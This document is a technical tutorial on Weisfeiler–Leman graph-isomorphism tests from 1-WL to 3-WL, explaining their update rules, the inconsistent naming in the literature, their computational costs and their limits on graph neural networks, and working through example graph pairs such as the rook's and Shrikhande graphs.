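# Graph-isomorphism tests between 1-WL and 3-WL

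## What do 1-WL and 3-WL compute?

The Weisfeiler–Leman tests, which go back to a 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman, are procedures for showing that two graphs differ in structure. They range from 1-WL, which is fast but fairly weak, to versions that separate far more graphs but take far more computation. Machine learning researchers took them up because of graph neural networks, which make predictions from graphs such as molecules, citation networks and road maps. The most common kind, the message-passing network, can never separate two graphs that 1-WL fails to separate. The 3-WL test does separate many such pairs, but in its usual form the time for one round grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Many proposed tests fall between 1-WL and 3-WL, and what each one adds is easier to follow after working through both by hand.

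### Graphs, isomorphism and multisets

A graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two different nodes. We write $n$ for the number of nodes and $m$ for the number of edges. The neighbours of a node $v$ are the nodes that share an edge with it. The set of neighbours is $N(v)$, and its size is the degree of $v$. The graph does not include how it is drawn or how its nodes are numbered.

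Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their nodes. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching $\pi$ from the nodes of the first graph to the nodes of the second such that $u$ and $v$ share an edge exactly when $\pi(u)$ and $\pi(v)$ do. A given matching is quick to check, but finding one is harder because there are $n!$ candidates, which is 720 for six nodes and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty. Nobody has found an algorithm for this graph isomorphism problem whose running time stays below a fixed power of $n$, or shown that the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check (*Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants*, 2026). The best worst-case bound is $n^{O(\log n)}$, from *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, November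 2026), which improved on the previous bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$.

The Weisfeiler–Leman tests compute a summary of each graph that does not depend on how its vertices are numbered, and then compare the summaries. Graphs with different summaries are not isomorphic, but non-isomorphic graphs can share a summary, so a match does not prove that two graphs are isomorphic.

The summaries use multisets, which are collections where order does not matter but repeats do. For example, $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ equals $\{\!\{a,b,a\}\!\}$ but differs from $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$. Multisets suit facts about a node's neighbours because the neighbours have no particular order and several may look alike.

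### The 1-WL test

The 1-WL test, also called colour refinement, gives every node a colour and then makes the colours more specific round by round. At the start all nodes have the same colour, or, if the nodes carry labels such as atom types, the label is the colour. Each round then applies

$$c^{t+1}(v)=\big(c^{t}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{t}(u) : u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

The new colour of $v$ is its old colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. These expressions quickly become long, so an implementation replaces each distinct one with a short name, such as the next unused integer. Both graphs have to use the same dictionary of names, because colour 3 in one run and colour 3 in another can stand for different expressions.

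Since the new colour contains the old one, nodes with different colours never become the same colour again, and the groups of same-coloured nodes can only split. The test stops when a round produces no new split, which happens after at most $n$ rounds. It separates the two graphs if some colour occurs more often in one than in the other.

The path $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$ and the star with one centre and three leaves both have four nodes and three edges. Every node starts white, so the colour counts agree. In the first round, the two ends of the path receive (white, $\{\!\{$white$\}\!\}$) and its two inner nodes receive (white, $\{\!\{$white, white$\}\!\}$). The star's three leaves receive the same colour as the ends of the path, and its centre receives (white, $\{\!\{$white, white, white$\}\!\}$), a colour that no node of the path has. The path has two nodes of the first colour and the star has three,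 so one round separates the graphs just by counting each node's neighbours.

A hexagon, six nodes in a single ring, and two separate triangles again have the same number of nodes and edges, six of each. They are not isomorphic, since only the hexagon is connected. But every node in either graph has two neighbours, so in the first round all twelve nodes receive (white, $\{\!\{$white, white$\}\!\}$). No group splits, and the test stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph.

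More rounds would not help. After $t$ rounds, a node's colour describes the branching pattern of walks of up to $t$ steps from that node. In both a triangle and a hexagon, each node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. A walk can return to its start after three steps only in the triangle, but the pattern does not record whether a walk has returned to a node or reached a new one. For the same reason, 1-WL gives identical results on any two graphs of equal size in which every node has degree $d$.

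Failures of this kind need a lot of regularity. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) cites a 1980 result of Babai and colleagues that two rounds of 1-WL are enough to identify most random graphs. So the test works very well on graphs without much structure, but is weaker on graphs with repeated parts. On the hexagon and the triangles, it misses whether two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other, even though this is a local property.

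### The 2-FWL test

The remedy is to colour pairs of nodes. The folklore two-dimensional test, 2-FWL, gives a colour to every ordered pair $(u,v)$, including pairs where $u=v$ and pairs with no edge between them. On a graph without labels there are three starting colours: "same" if $u=v$, "edge" if the two nodes are neighbours, and "gap" if they are different nodes without an edge. Each round then applies

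$$c^{t+1}(u,v)=\big(c^{t}(u,v),\ \{\!\{\,(c^{t}(u,w),\,c^{t}(w,v)) : w\in V\,\}\!\}\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of all nodes. For each possible stopover $w$, the test notes the colour of the first leg, from $u$ to $w$, together with the colour of the second leg, from $w$ to $v$. It then collects these two-part entries in a multiset with $n$ members. It stops, and compares counts, in the same way as 1-WL.

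On the hexagon and the two triangles the starting colours are no use. Each graph has 36 ordered pairs, and in each of them 6 are "same", 12 are "edge" and 18 are "gap". The difference comes out in the first round. Pick any edge $(u,v)$ and let $w$ run over all six nodes:

| Colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ | Edge in a triangle | Edge in the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| same, edge ($w=u$) | 1 | 1 |
| edge, same ($w=v$) | 1 | 1 |
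| edge, edge | 1 | 0 |
| edge, gap | 0 | 1 |
| gap, edge | 0 | 1 |
| gap, gap | 3 | 2 |

The third row counts the common neighbours of $u$ and $v$. The ends of an edge share one neighbour in a triangle and none in a hexagon. All twelve "edge" pairs of the triangles therefore get a new colour that no pair in the hexagon has, so the test separates the graphs after one round.

The same step can be seen algebraically. Write the graph as its adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ if the two nodes share an edge and a 0 otherwise. The entry of $A^2$ at $(u,v)$ is $\sum_w A_{uw}A_{wv}$, which counts the common neighbours of $u$ and $v$, as in the third row of the table. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019) built a neural network on this idea in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*. Each block applies small ordinary networks to the vector at every pair of nodes and then multiplies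 the resulting matrices. They proved that this is enough to match 3-WL.

### Which test is "2-WL"?

The unexplained switch from 2-FWL to 3-WL in the last sentence is very common in the literature, which uses two numbering systems. The name "2-WL" refers to a different test in each.

The trouble starts with a second way of colouring pairs. In place of one multiset of two-part entries, it keeps two multisets of single colours:

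$$c^{t+1}(u,v)=\big(c^{t}(u,v),\ \{\!\{c^{t}(w,v) : w\in V\}\!\},\ \{\!\{c^{t}(u,w) : w\in V\}\!\}\big).$$

Machine learning papers call this test 2-WL. It starts with the same colours as before and reads the same colours, but it collects those of the two legs separately. For an edge $(u,v)$ in either the hexagon or a triangle, each of the two multisets contains one "same", two "edge" and three "gap". The test records that $u$ and $v$ each have two neighbours, but not whether they share one, so it cannot separate this pair of graphs, and neither can 1-WL. In general, 2-WL in this sense separates exactly the graphs that 1-WL separates, which is one of the standard facts that Maron and colleagues list.

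The 3-WL test applies the same kind of rule to ordered triples. A triple $(u,v,w)$ starts with a colour that records which of its members coincide and which share edges. Each round adds three multisets to the triple's colour, one for each position. The multiset for a position contains the colours of all the triples formed by putting each node of the graph in that position. The starting colours already distinguish the two graphs in the running example, because the two triangles contain twelve ordered triples of mutually adjacent nodes, six for each triangle, and the hexagon contains none.

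So 3-WL, which uses separate multisets on triples, has the same power as 2-FWL, which uses a joint multiset on pairs. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert et al., 2018) gives the general rule, taken from Grohe and Otto, that $k$-WL has the same power as the folklore test on tuples one shorter. It is easy to believe that 3-WL is at least as powerful as 2-FWL. A triple $(u,w,v)$ contains both pairs $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$, so when 3-WL lets the middle position run over all nodes, it picks up the joint information that 2-FWL uses. Proving that 3-WL is no more powerful is harder, and the usual proof uses a logic with counting.

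Much of theoretical computer science never uses the version with separate multisets, so "$k$-WL" there means the folklore test on $k$-tuples, and "2-WL" means the strong test on pairs.

| What receives a colour | What the update collects | Name in machine learning | Name in theory | Same power as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nodes | one multiset over neighbours | 1-WL | 1-WL | machine-learning 2-WL |
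| ordered pairs | two separate multisets | 2-WL | no common name | 1-WL |
| ordered pairs | one multiset of two-part entries | 2-FWL | 2-WL | machine-learning 3-WL |
| ordered triples | three separate multisets | 3-WL | no common name | 2-FWL |

The name "2-WL" refers to a test equivalent to 1-WL in one naming system and to a test equivalent to 3-WL in the other, so a theorem that some network "is as strong as 2-WL" could mean that it is as strong as 1-WL or as strong as 3-WL.

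The surest way to tell which numbering a paper uses is to look at the update formula. The folklore rule puts the colours of several tuples together inside one pair of multiset braces, while the machine-learning rule gives each position its own braces. If there is no formula, a remark that 1-WL and 2-WL are equally strong shows that the paper uses the machine-learning numbering, since the remark is true only there. Familiar theorems can also help. Peltonen and Wattenhofer write that 4-WL identifies every planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges), and they credit Kiefer and colleagues, who call the same test 3-WL. They warn of this shift and explain that subtracting one from the machine-learning number gives the theory number. A title can be a clue too. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* (2026) is about the test on pairs ($k=2$), which is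 2-FWL.

Subtracting one does not work for 1-WL, which means colour refinement in both systems. Maron and colleagues point out that with $k=1$, under either tuple rule, each node collects the colours of all nodes, not just its neighbours. Every node then gets the same multiset, so no colour class ever splits. Colour refinement therefore needs a separate rule that uses edges, and it is numbered 1 by tradition.

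From here on the machine-learning numbering applies throughout, and "3-WL" and "2-FWL" are two names for one level of power.

### What the two tests cost

In one round of 1-WL, every node looks up the colours of its neighbours. Each edge is used once from either end, so a round takes $2m$ look-ups, and the test stores $n$ colours. In one round of 2-FWL, each of the $n^2$ pairs looks up two colours for each of $n$ intermediate nodes, so a round takes $2n^3$ look-ups, and the test stores $n^2$ colours. Running 3-WL directly on triples takes $3n^4$ look-ups per round and stores $n^3$ colours. It distinguishes the same graphs as 2-FWL, so anyone who wants that power runs the test on pairs.

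As an example, we use a sparse graph with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges, so a node has four neighbours on average. We assume that a colour takes eight bytes and that a computer does a billion look-ups a second.

| | 1-WL | 2-FWL | 3-WL on triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours stored | 10,000 | $10^8$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Memory for colours | 80 kilobytes | 800 megabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Look-ups per round | 40,000 | $2\times10^{12}$ | $3\times10^{16}$ |
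| Time per round | 40 microseconds | 33 minutes | about 11 months |

These counts are for the plain update rules and exclude the work of sorting and naming colours. Better implementations take fewer steps (all of 1-WL can finish in roughly $m\log n$ steps), but they do not eliminate the gap of fifty million to one.

The number of rounds hardly changes the comparison. 1-WL takes at most $n$ rounds, and *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* proves a bound proportional to $n$ for 2-FWL, slightly better than the earlier $n\log n$. The number of pairs alone would allow nearly $n^2$ rounds. 2-FWL needs more computation in each round because it colours every pair of vertices, even when the graph is sparse. In the example, only 40,000 of the hundred million pairs are edges.

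A neural network needs even more memory than the test, because it stores a vector instead of a colour for each node or pair. If each vector has 64 numbers of four bytes, one layer takes about 2.6 megabytes for the nodes of this graph and about 26 gigabytes for its pairs, and training normally means keeping the vectors of every layer. Running time is easier to reduce. In a network like that of Maron and colleagues, it goes into matrix multiplication, for which there are faster methods than the schoolbook one, which takes $n^3$ steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes one that lowers the exponent to at most 9/4. That bound applies to very large matrices, and the network would still have to store $n^2$ vectors.

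The computational demands of 3-WL matter little for small graphs and are an argument against it only for graphs with thousands of nodes or more. A molecule with 25 heavy atoms has 625 ordered pairs, and a round of 2-FWL on it takes about 31,000 look-ups, fewer than 1-WL needs on the large graph above.

### The bound on message-passing networks

A message-passing network is 1-WL with vectors for colours. Every node starts with a feature vector $h^0(v)$, and each layer computes

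$$h^{t+1}(v)=\mathrm{upd}\big(h^{t}(v),\ \mathrm{agg}(\{\!\{h^{t}(u) : u\in N(v)\}\!\})\big),$$

where agg condenses the neighbours' vectors into one, for instance by adding them up, and upd combines the result with the node's own vector. Both contain weights that training adjusts. After the last layer the network pools all the node vectors, again often by a sum, and computes its prediction from the total.

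Morris and colleagues proved that two nodes with the same 1-WL colour after $t$ rounds have the same vector after $t$ layers, whatever the weights. Xu and colleagues found the same limit at about the same time. The proof is a short induction. Suppose the statement holds up to round $t$, and let two nodes have the same colour after round $t+1$. By the update formula, they had the same colour at round $t$ and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. So they have the same vector at layer $t$, and their neighbours have the same multiset of vectors. The functions agg and upd then receive identical inputs for both nodes, so the nodes also have the same vector at layer $t+1$. If 1-WL finds equal colour counts in two graphs, the graphs therefore have the same multiset of node vectors, and pooling gives the same total.

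The proof holds whatever the functions are, so more width, depth or training data does not change the result. If all twelve nodes in the hexagon and the two triangles start with the same features, they have equal vectors at every layer, and the network must give both graphs the same answer. Peyré (2026) shows in *Universality and invariance* that the prediction for at least one of the graphs must therefore be off by at least half the difference between their true values. If the task is to count triangles, the true values are 0 and 2, so every message-passing network is off by at least 1 on at least one of these graphs.

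The bound assumes that the initial features don't identify individual nodes. If each node had a unique number as a feature, the network could distinguish the two graphs, but renumbering the nodes could then change its output.

A network can distinguish everything 1-WL does only if it maps different multisets of neighbour vectors to different results. Summing can do this. If each colour is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the sum over the neighbours counts how many have each colour, which determines the multiset. Morris and colleagues showed that even a very plain layer, which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, can match 1-WL round for round. This requires suitable weights and linearly independent starting vectors for different labels.

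If all nodes start with the same vector, a network that averages over neighbours cannot separate the four-node path from the four-node star, although 1-WL separates them in its first round. The average of one, two or three copies of a vector is that same vector, so all eight nodes have the same vector after every layer, and the network gives both graphs the same output. Taking the maximum over neighbours fails for the same reason.

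Peyré gives a careful recent statement of when equality holds. For graphs up to some fixed size, two graphs have the same colour counts after $L$ rounds of 1-WL if and only if every network with $L$ rounds of message passing gives them the same output. The networks in this theorem sum nonlinear messages from the neighbours, feed the node's own state into the update separately, pool by a sum, and may be as wide as necessary. Peyré excludes fixed width, averaging, and layers that consist of one linear graph convolution and a simple nonlinearity, and describes the widely used network of Kipf and Welling, which rescales messages by degree, as a narrower family. A network with three rounds of message passing can distinguish only the graphs that three rounds of 1-WL can, so it cannot separate a pair for which the test needs ten. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but does not establish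 whether training finds them.

### Why look between the two

A network with only the power of 1-WL cannot learn to count triangles, however long it is trained, while one with the power of 3-WL can but has to store a vector for every pair of nodes. 3-WL is not a natural stopping point either, since for every $k\ge 2$ there are pairs of graphs that $(k+1)$-WL separates and $k$-WL does not. Any test that is practical on large graphs will miss some differences, so someone designing a network for them has to weigh each gain in power against the extra time and memory it requires.

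1-WL needs little extra computation to separate the hexagon from the two triangles. The missing information is one number per edge, the count of common neighbours, which can be found by comparing the neighbour lists of the edge's two ends. In the graph with 10,000 nodes, if the degrees are all close to the average of four, this takes about eight steps per edge, or 160,000 steps in total, and is done only once. If 1-WL then uses the number on each edge along with the colour of the neighbour at the other end, it separates the hexagon from the triangles in its first round and still stores one colour per node. A single round of 2-FWL on the 10,000-node graph takes two trillion look-ups.

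## Which pairs of graphs does 1-WL confuse and 3-WL separate?

Counting common neighbours on each edge lets 1-WL separate the hexagon from the two triangles, but not some other pairs of graphs. Judging a new test therefore requires several pairs whose graphs differ in different ways.

To prove that 1-WL confuses two graphs, it is enough to sort their nodes into groups so that corresponding groups have equal sizes and nodes in the same group, in either graph, have the same number of neighbours in each group, including their own. Nodes in the same group then start with the same colour and collect the same multiset of neighbour colours in every round, so the colour counts of the two graphs always agree. For two regular graphs of the same size and degree, a single group containing all the nodes is enough.

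### The triangular prism and K3,3

1-WL cannot distinguish the triangular prism from $K_{3,3}$. The prism is a small triangle inside a large one, with each inner corner connected to the nearest outer corner. $K_{3,3}$ has three nodes on the left and three on the right, with every left node connected to every right node. Both graphs have six nodes and nine edges, and every node has three neighbours, so 1-WL stops at once without separating them.

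The prism contains two triangles. $K_{3,3}$ contains none, because every edge crosses from one side to the other, so a walk can return to its start only after an even number of steps. The first round of 2-FWL separates the graphs because the ends of each triangle edge in the prism share one neighbour, while the ends of an edge in $K_{3,3}$ share none.

The prism is the complement of the hexagon, meaning that it connects exactly those nodes that are not neighbours in the hexagon, and $K_{3,3}$ is the complement of the two triangles. Replacing both graphs in a pair with their complements never changes whether 1-WL or 2-FWL separates them, so every pair in this section gives another such pair.

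### The 8-cycle and two 4-cycles

A ring of eight nodes and two separate rings of four both have eight nodes and eight edges, and every node has degree two. Neither graph has a triangle, so the endpoints of every edge have no common neighbours. 1-WL therefore cannot distinguish the graphs, even with common-neighbour counts as edge labels.

2-FWL still separates the graphs in its first round, because it also colours pairs of non-adjacent nodes. Opposite corners of a 4-cycle share two neighbours, whereas no two nodes of the 8-cycle share more than one. The distinguishing feature is the 4-cycle, which occurs twice in one graph and never in the other.

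The same feature separates two larger graphs from chemistry, which Sato (2020) gives in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*. Decaprismane and dodecahedrane both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀, and every carbon atom in each molecule has three carbon neighbours. The carbon skeleton of decaprismane is two rings of ten atoms with a bond between each pair of matching atoms, which makes ten 4-cycles. The skeleton of dodecahedrane is the dodecahedron, whose shortest cycles are pentagons.

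A ring of $2k$ nodes and two rings of $k$ nodes are harder to separate when $k$ is large. Neither graph has a cycle shorter than $k$, so a test that only adds counts of cycles up to some fixed length to 1-WL cannot separate them once $k$ exceeds that length. With enough rounds, 2-FWL separates all of these pairs because its colours depend on whether any path connects two nodes.

### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

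The pairs so far are regular, but 1-WL also confuses some graphs whose nodes differ in degree. One such pair is the carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl, two molecules with the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin's skeleton is two hexagons that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl's is two pentagons joined by an extra edge. Both skeletons have ten nodes and eleven edges, with two nodes of degree three and eight of degree two.

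Three groups are enough to prove that 1-WL stalls:

| Group | Nodes in each graph | Neighbours of each node |
|---|---|---|
| junction (degree three) | 2 | one junction, two next-to-junction |
| next to a junction | 4 | one junction, one outer |
| outer | 4 | one next-to-junction, one outer |

The table is the same for both molecules. Adding the hydrogen atoms does not help 1-WL separate them, since in either molecule a carbon with three carbon neighbours has one hydrogen and a carbon with two carbon neighbours has two. Sato points out that, similarly, attaching one new node to every node of a regular pair gives a non-regular pair that 1-WL still cannot separate.

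2-FWL needs two rounds to separate decalin from bicyclopentyl. Neither skeleton has a triangle or a 4-cycle, and the first round gives equal counts for both, but it does distinguish non-adjacent pairs of nodes that share a neighbour from those that do not. The second round separates the graphs because each edge of a pentagon has an opposite corner two steps from both of its ends. No edge of decalin has such a node, because all cycles in decalin have even length. Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, express the difference as a count of closed walks, which are walks that end where they began. Decalin has no closed walks of length five, and bicyclopentyl has 20, since each pentagon has five starting points and two directions.

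In a smaller version of this pair, one graph is two squares that share an edge, and the other is two triangles joined by an edge. Each graph has six nodes and seven edges, and a triangle count separates them.

### Rings with skip links

*Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (2019) introduced a family of regular graphs that later papers often use as test cases. Each graph has $M$ nodes on a circle, and each node is connected to the nodes one step and $R$ steps away in both directions. The definition requires $M$ and $R$ to have no common factor, so that the $R$-step links also form one ring through all the nodes. Because every node has four neighbours, 1-WL cannot distinguish between graphs in this family with the same $M$.

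With eleven nodes, a skip of two gives eleven triangles, one for each set of three consecutive nodes. A skip of three gives no triangles, because a triangle would need three steps around the ring that add up to 0 or ±11, and three steps of ±1 or ±3 add up to an odd number between −9 and 9. Different skips can still give the same graph up to isomorphism. With eleven nodes, skips of two and five give isomorphic graphs, where the ring edges of one correspond to the skip links of the other.

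The usual dataset has ten graphs with 41 nodes each. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (2023) lists their skips as 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. Every other permitted skip gives a copy of one of these graphs, so the ten are the whole family for 41 nodes. Only the graph with skip 2 contains triangles, so counting triangles separates it from the other nine but separates none of the 36 pairs among those nine. 3-WL separates all ten. Because 41 is prime, the adjacency matrices of any two of the graphs have different eigenvalues, so the two graphs have different numbers of closed walks of some length. The colours of 2-FWL determine all these numbers.

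### Where 3-WL fails as well

The next pair, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, is at the upper end of the gap between 1-WL and 3-WL. Both graphs have the 16 squares of a 4×4 board as nodes. In the rook's graph, two squares are neighbours if they lie in the same row or column. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps around, so the last row borders the first and the last column borders the first. Each square's neighbours are the squares directly left, right, above and below it, and the diagonal squares to its upper right and lower left. Every node in both graphs has six neighbours.

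In both graphs, any two adjacent nodes also have exactly two common neighbours, and so do any two non-adjacent nodes. A regular graph is strongly regular if each of these two counts is constant. Its parameters are $(n,d,\lambda,\mu)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $d$ is the degree, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the numbers of common neighbours of adjacent and non-adjacent nodes. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are the only two with parameters (16,6,2,2), by a theorem of Shrikhande cited in *All polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices are Schurian* (2026). No smaller non-isomorphic strongly regular graphs have the same parameters as each other, according to *A graph isomorphism invariant based on neighborhood aggregation* (2023).

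2-FWL stalls immediately on any strongly regular graph. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (2020) proves this by going through the three starting colours. A "same" pair $(u,u)$ always collects one (same, same), $d$ times (edge, edge) and $n-1-d$ times (gap, gap). For the other pairs, the cases $w=u$ and $w=v$ give one entry each, and the remaining nodes $w$ give these counts:

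| Colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ | $(u,v)$ is an edge | $(u,v)$ is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| edge, edge | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ |
| edge, gap | $d-1-\lambda$ | $d-\mu$ |
| gap, edge | $d-1-\lambda$ | $d-\mu$ |
| gap, gap | $n-2d+\lambda$ | $n-2-2d+\mu$ |

Only the parameters appear in the table, so all edges receive one colour and all non-edges receive another. The test therefore ends with the three colours it started with, for vertices, edges and non-edges. These colours occur $n$, $nd$ and $n(n-1-d)$ times, which is 16, 96 and 144 for both of our graphs. 2-FWL, and so 3-WL, therefore cannot distinguish two strongly regular graphs with equal parameters.

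The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph differ close to every node. Grohe and Neuen (2020), in *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem*, compare the edges among a node's six neighbours. These neighbours form two triangles in the rook's graph, one from the node's row and one from its column, and a hexagon in the Shrikhande graph. Both arrangements have six edges, so every node lies in six triangles in either graph, and each graph has 32 triangles. But a node and a triangle among its neighbours form a 4-clique, which is four nodes all adjacent to one another. The rook's graph has eight 4-cliques, one for each row and column, and the Shrikhande graph has none.

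Non-adjacent squares show the same difference. In both graphs, any two of them have two common neighbours. These neighbours are never adjacent to each other in the rook's graph, but in the Shrikhande graph they are adjacent for six of the nine non-neighbours of any square. Checking whether they are adjacent takes four nodes at once, the two squares and both common neighbours, while 2-FWL combines a pair with only one further node at a time.

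A test that separates this pair can do something 3-WL cannot, but it need not be stronger than 3-WL overall. *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021) uses the pair to make this point about a test that passes colours between cliques. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* (2021) shows that even plain 1-WL separates the two graphs after any one edge is deleted from each.

A larger test set contains 15 graphs, all with parameters (25,12,5,6). *Paulus-Rozenfeld graphs*, a reference page on them, credits Paulus with finding them in 1973 and Rozenfeld with an exhaustive search that year that found no others. The 15 graphs make 105 pairs, and 3-WL separates none of them. Two of the graphs have no symmetry, while the most symmetric, the Paley graph, has 600 symmetries. All 15 have 250 triangles, but most differ in their larger cliques. For example, the Paley graph has fifteen 5-cliques,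 and thirteen of the others have three each. Counting maximal cliques (those that no further node can extend) by size still leaves three of the 105 pairs tied, so a test that handles the rook's graph by counting cliques may still fail on part of this set.

### How rare such pairs are

The result that 1-WL identifies most random graphs rests on a simple procedure. *Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) proved that this procedure identifies almost all graphs, meaning that the share of $n$-node graphs it identifies approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The procedure takes the roughly $3\log_2 n$ nodes of highest degree, about 30 in a graph with a thousand nodes. In almost all graphs these nodes all have different degrees, so they can be told apart by degree alone. Every other node then receives a code that lists which of the high-degree nodes are its neighbours, and in almost all graphs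 no two codes are the same.

1-WL includes both steps. Its first round gives each node its degree, and its second adds the degrees of the node's neighbours, which determine the code. After that, every node has a unique colour, so the colours of a node's neighbours identify them individually.

The proof bounds the probability of failure by $n^{-1/7}$ for large $n$, and this bound is below one per cent only above $10^{14}$ nodes. The bound is weak because the proof analyses a simpler procedure than full 1-WL. Babai and colleagues report a later result by Babai and Kučera that the probability of failure for full 1-WL falls exponentially in $n$.

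1-WL fails on every pair of regular graphs with equal size and degree. This is compatible with the theorem because regular graphs are a tiny share of all graphs. In *Distinguishing Vertices of Random Graphs*, Bollobás (1982) counted how many nodes lie at each distance from a given node. For any fixed degree of at least three, these counts differ from node to node in almost every regular graph. The colours of 2-FWL determine distances, so 2-FWL identifies almost all regular graphs of that degree. Strongly regular graphs are exceptions. For example, 32,548 of them share the parameters (36,15,6,6), which makes about 530 million pairs that 3-WL cannot separate.

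Most regular graphs need much less than 2-FWL. *Canonical Labelling of Random Regular Graphs*, by Isaev, Makai and colleagues, covers random regular graphs whose degree grows with the number of nodes $n$ but does not come too close to it. With probability approaching 1, 1-WL gives every node in such a graph its own colour if the starting colours distinguish any nodes. Using the number of triangles at each node as its starting colour is enough.

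Balcilar and colleagues tested every pair of connected graphs with eight nodes, nearly 62 million pairs drawn from 11,117 graphs. Degree counts separate about 99.5 per cent of the pairs. 1-WL fails to separate 312 pairs, about one in 200,000, while 3-WL separates them all. Those 312 pairs involve at most 624 graphs, under six per cent of the total. Only 28 of them are pairs of regular graphs, so failures on irregular graphs, like the one on decalin and bicyclopentyl, are more common at this size.

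These results all count each graph once or draw graphs at random, but the graphs people collect are not random. Balcilar and colleagues argue that 1-WL rarely fails in practice either, because most real datasets attach features to nodes and edges. Those features help less with molecules like decalin, whose skeleton has only carbon atoms and single bonds. Failures of 3-WL are harder to find. In *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2022) call it "highly non-trivial" to come up with graphs that defeat it.

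### The pairs side by side

| Graphs | Nodes | Degrees | A feature that differs | Does 3-WL separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangular prism, $K_{3,3}$ | 6 | all 3 | triangles: 2 and 0 | yes |
| 8-cycle, two 4-cycles | 8 | all 2 | 4-cycles: 0 and 2 | yes |
| decalin, bicyclopentyl | 10 | two of 3, eight of 2 | 5-cycles: 0 and 2 | yes |
| decaprismane, dodecahedrane | 20 | all 3 | 4-cycles: 10 and 0 | yes |
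| skip-link rings, skips 2 and 3 | 11 | all 4 | triangles: 11 and 0 | yes |
| ten skip-link rings | 41 | all 4 | closed walks of some length | yes, all 45 pairs |
| 4×4 rook's graph, Shrikhande graph | 16 | all 6 | 4-cliques: 8 and 0 | no |
| 15 strongly regular graphs | 25 | all 12 | maximal cliques by size, for 102 of 105 pairs | no, none of the pairs |

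## How is one test proved strictly stronger than another?

A proof that test A is strictly stronger than test B has two parts. The first uses the update rules to show that A separates every pair of graphs that B separates. The second gives one pair that A separates and B does not. Both parts are needed. For example, separating the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph does not by itself make a test stronger than 3-WL, because the test must also separate every pair that 3-WL separates, and no list of examples can cover them all.

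### Computing one test's colours from the other's

The argument from the update rules is usually a simulation. It shows that someone who knew only the colour A gives a node could work out the colour B gives it, without looking at the graph. Write $a^t(v)$ and $b^t(v)$ for the two colours of node $v$ after $t$ rounds. The claim is that every round has a function $f_t$ with

$$b^t(v)=f_t\big(a^t(v)\big)$$

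for every node $v$ of every graph. The proof goes by induction over rounds. Both tests usually start from the same colours, so $f_0$ changes nothing. For the step, assume that $f_t$ exists and show that A's colour after round $t+1$ contains everything that B's update reads.

Suppose A gives two graphs equal colour counts after every round. Applying $f_t$ to each colour in two equal multisets gives two equal multisets, so B's counts are also equal. B therefore cannot separate any pair that A fails to separate. The proof that message-passing networks cannot be stronger than 1-WL has this form, with 1-WL as A and the network as B.

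The function has to be the same for both graphs. For example, suppose a test paints every node white. All nodes of the hexagon have the same 1-WL colour, so "white" determines that colour, and the same is true of $K_{3,3}$. But the 1-WL colour differs between the graphs, because their nodes have degrees two and three, so no single function can map "white" to the right colour in both. 1-WL therefore separates the two graphs, which the all-white test cannot do.

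The round numbers do not have to match. For example, if A's colour after round $2t$ determines B's colour after round $t$, A separates everything that B does, though it may need up to twice as many rounds.

A simulation is enough to prove the claim, but two tests can be equally strong without one. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of colour refinement (1-WL) and a variant that also collects colours from non-neighbours. 1-WL gives a node of a triangle and a node of a hexagon the same colour after every round. The variant gives them different colours, because the triangle node has no non-neighbours and the hexagon node has three. The variant still separates no more pairs of graphs than 1-WL, since 1-WL already separates graphs of different sizes by counting nodes. Proofs of this kind therefore first assume that the two graphs have equal colour counts and then compare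 nodes.

To prove that two tests are equally powerful, one shows that each can simulate the other. Huang and Villar (2022) take this approach in *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* to argue that 2-WL and 1-WL are equally powerful, using induction to equate the 2-WL colour of a pair with the 1-WL colours of its two nodes. The pair's colour also records whether the nodes are equal, adjacent or neither. In their example of a hexagon and two triangles, 1-WL gives every node the same colour, but 2-WL gives edges and non-edges different colours. This extra information does not help 2-WL distinguish graphs.

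### What a single pair proves

One pair of graphs that A separates and B does not is enough to prove strictness, because it refutes the claim that B separates every pair A does. It does not show how often the difference matters. A test that separates every pair 1-WL does, plus a single pair of thousand-node graphs, is strictly stronger than 1-WL in the same sense as 3-WL is.

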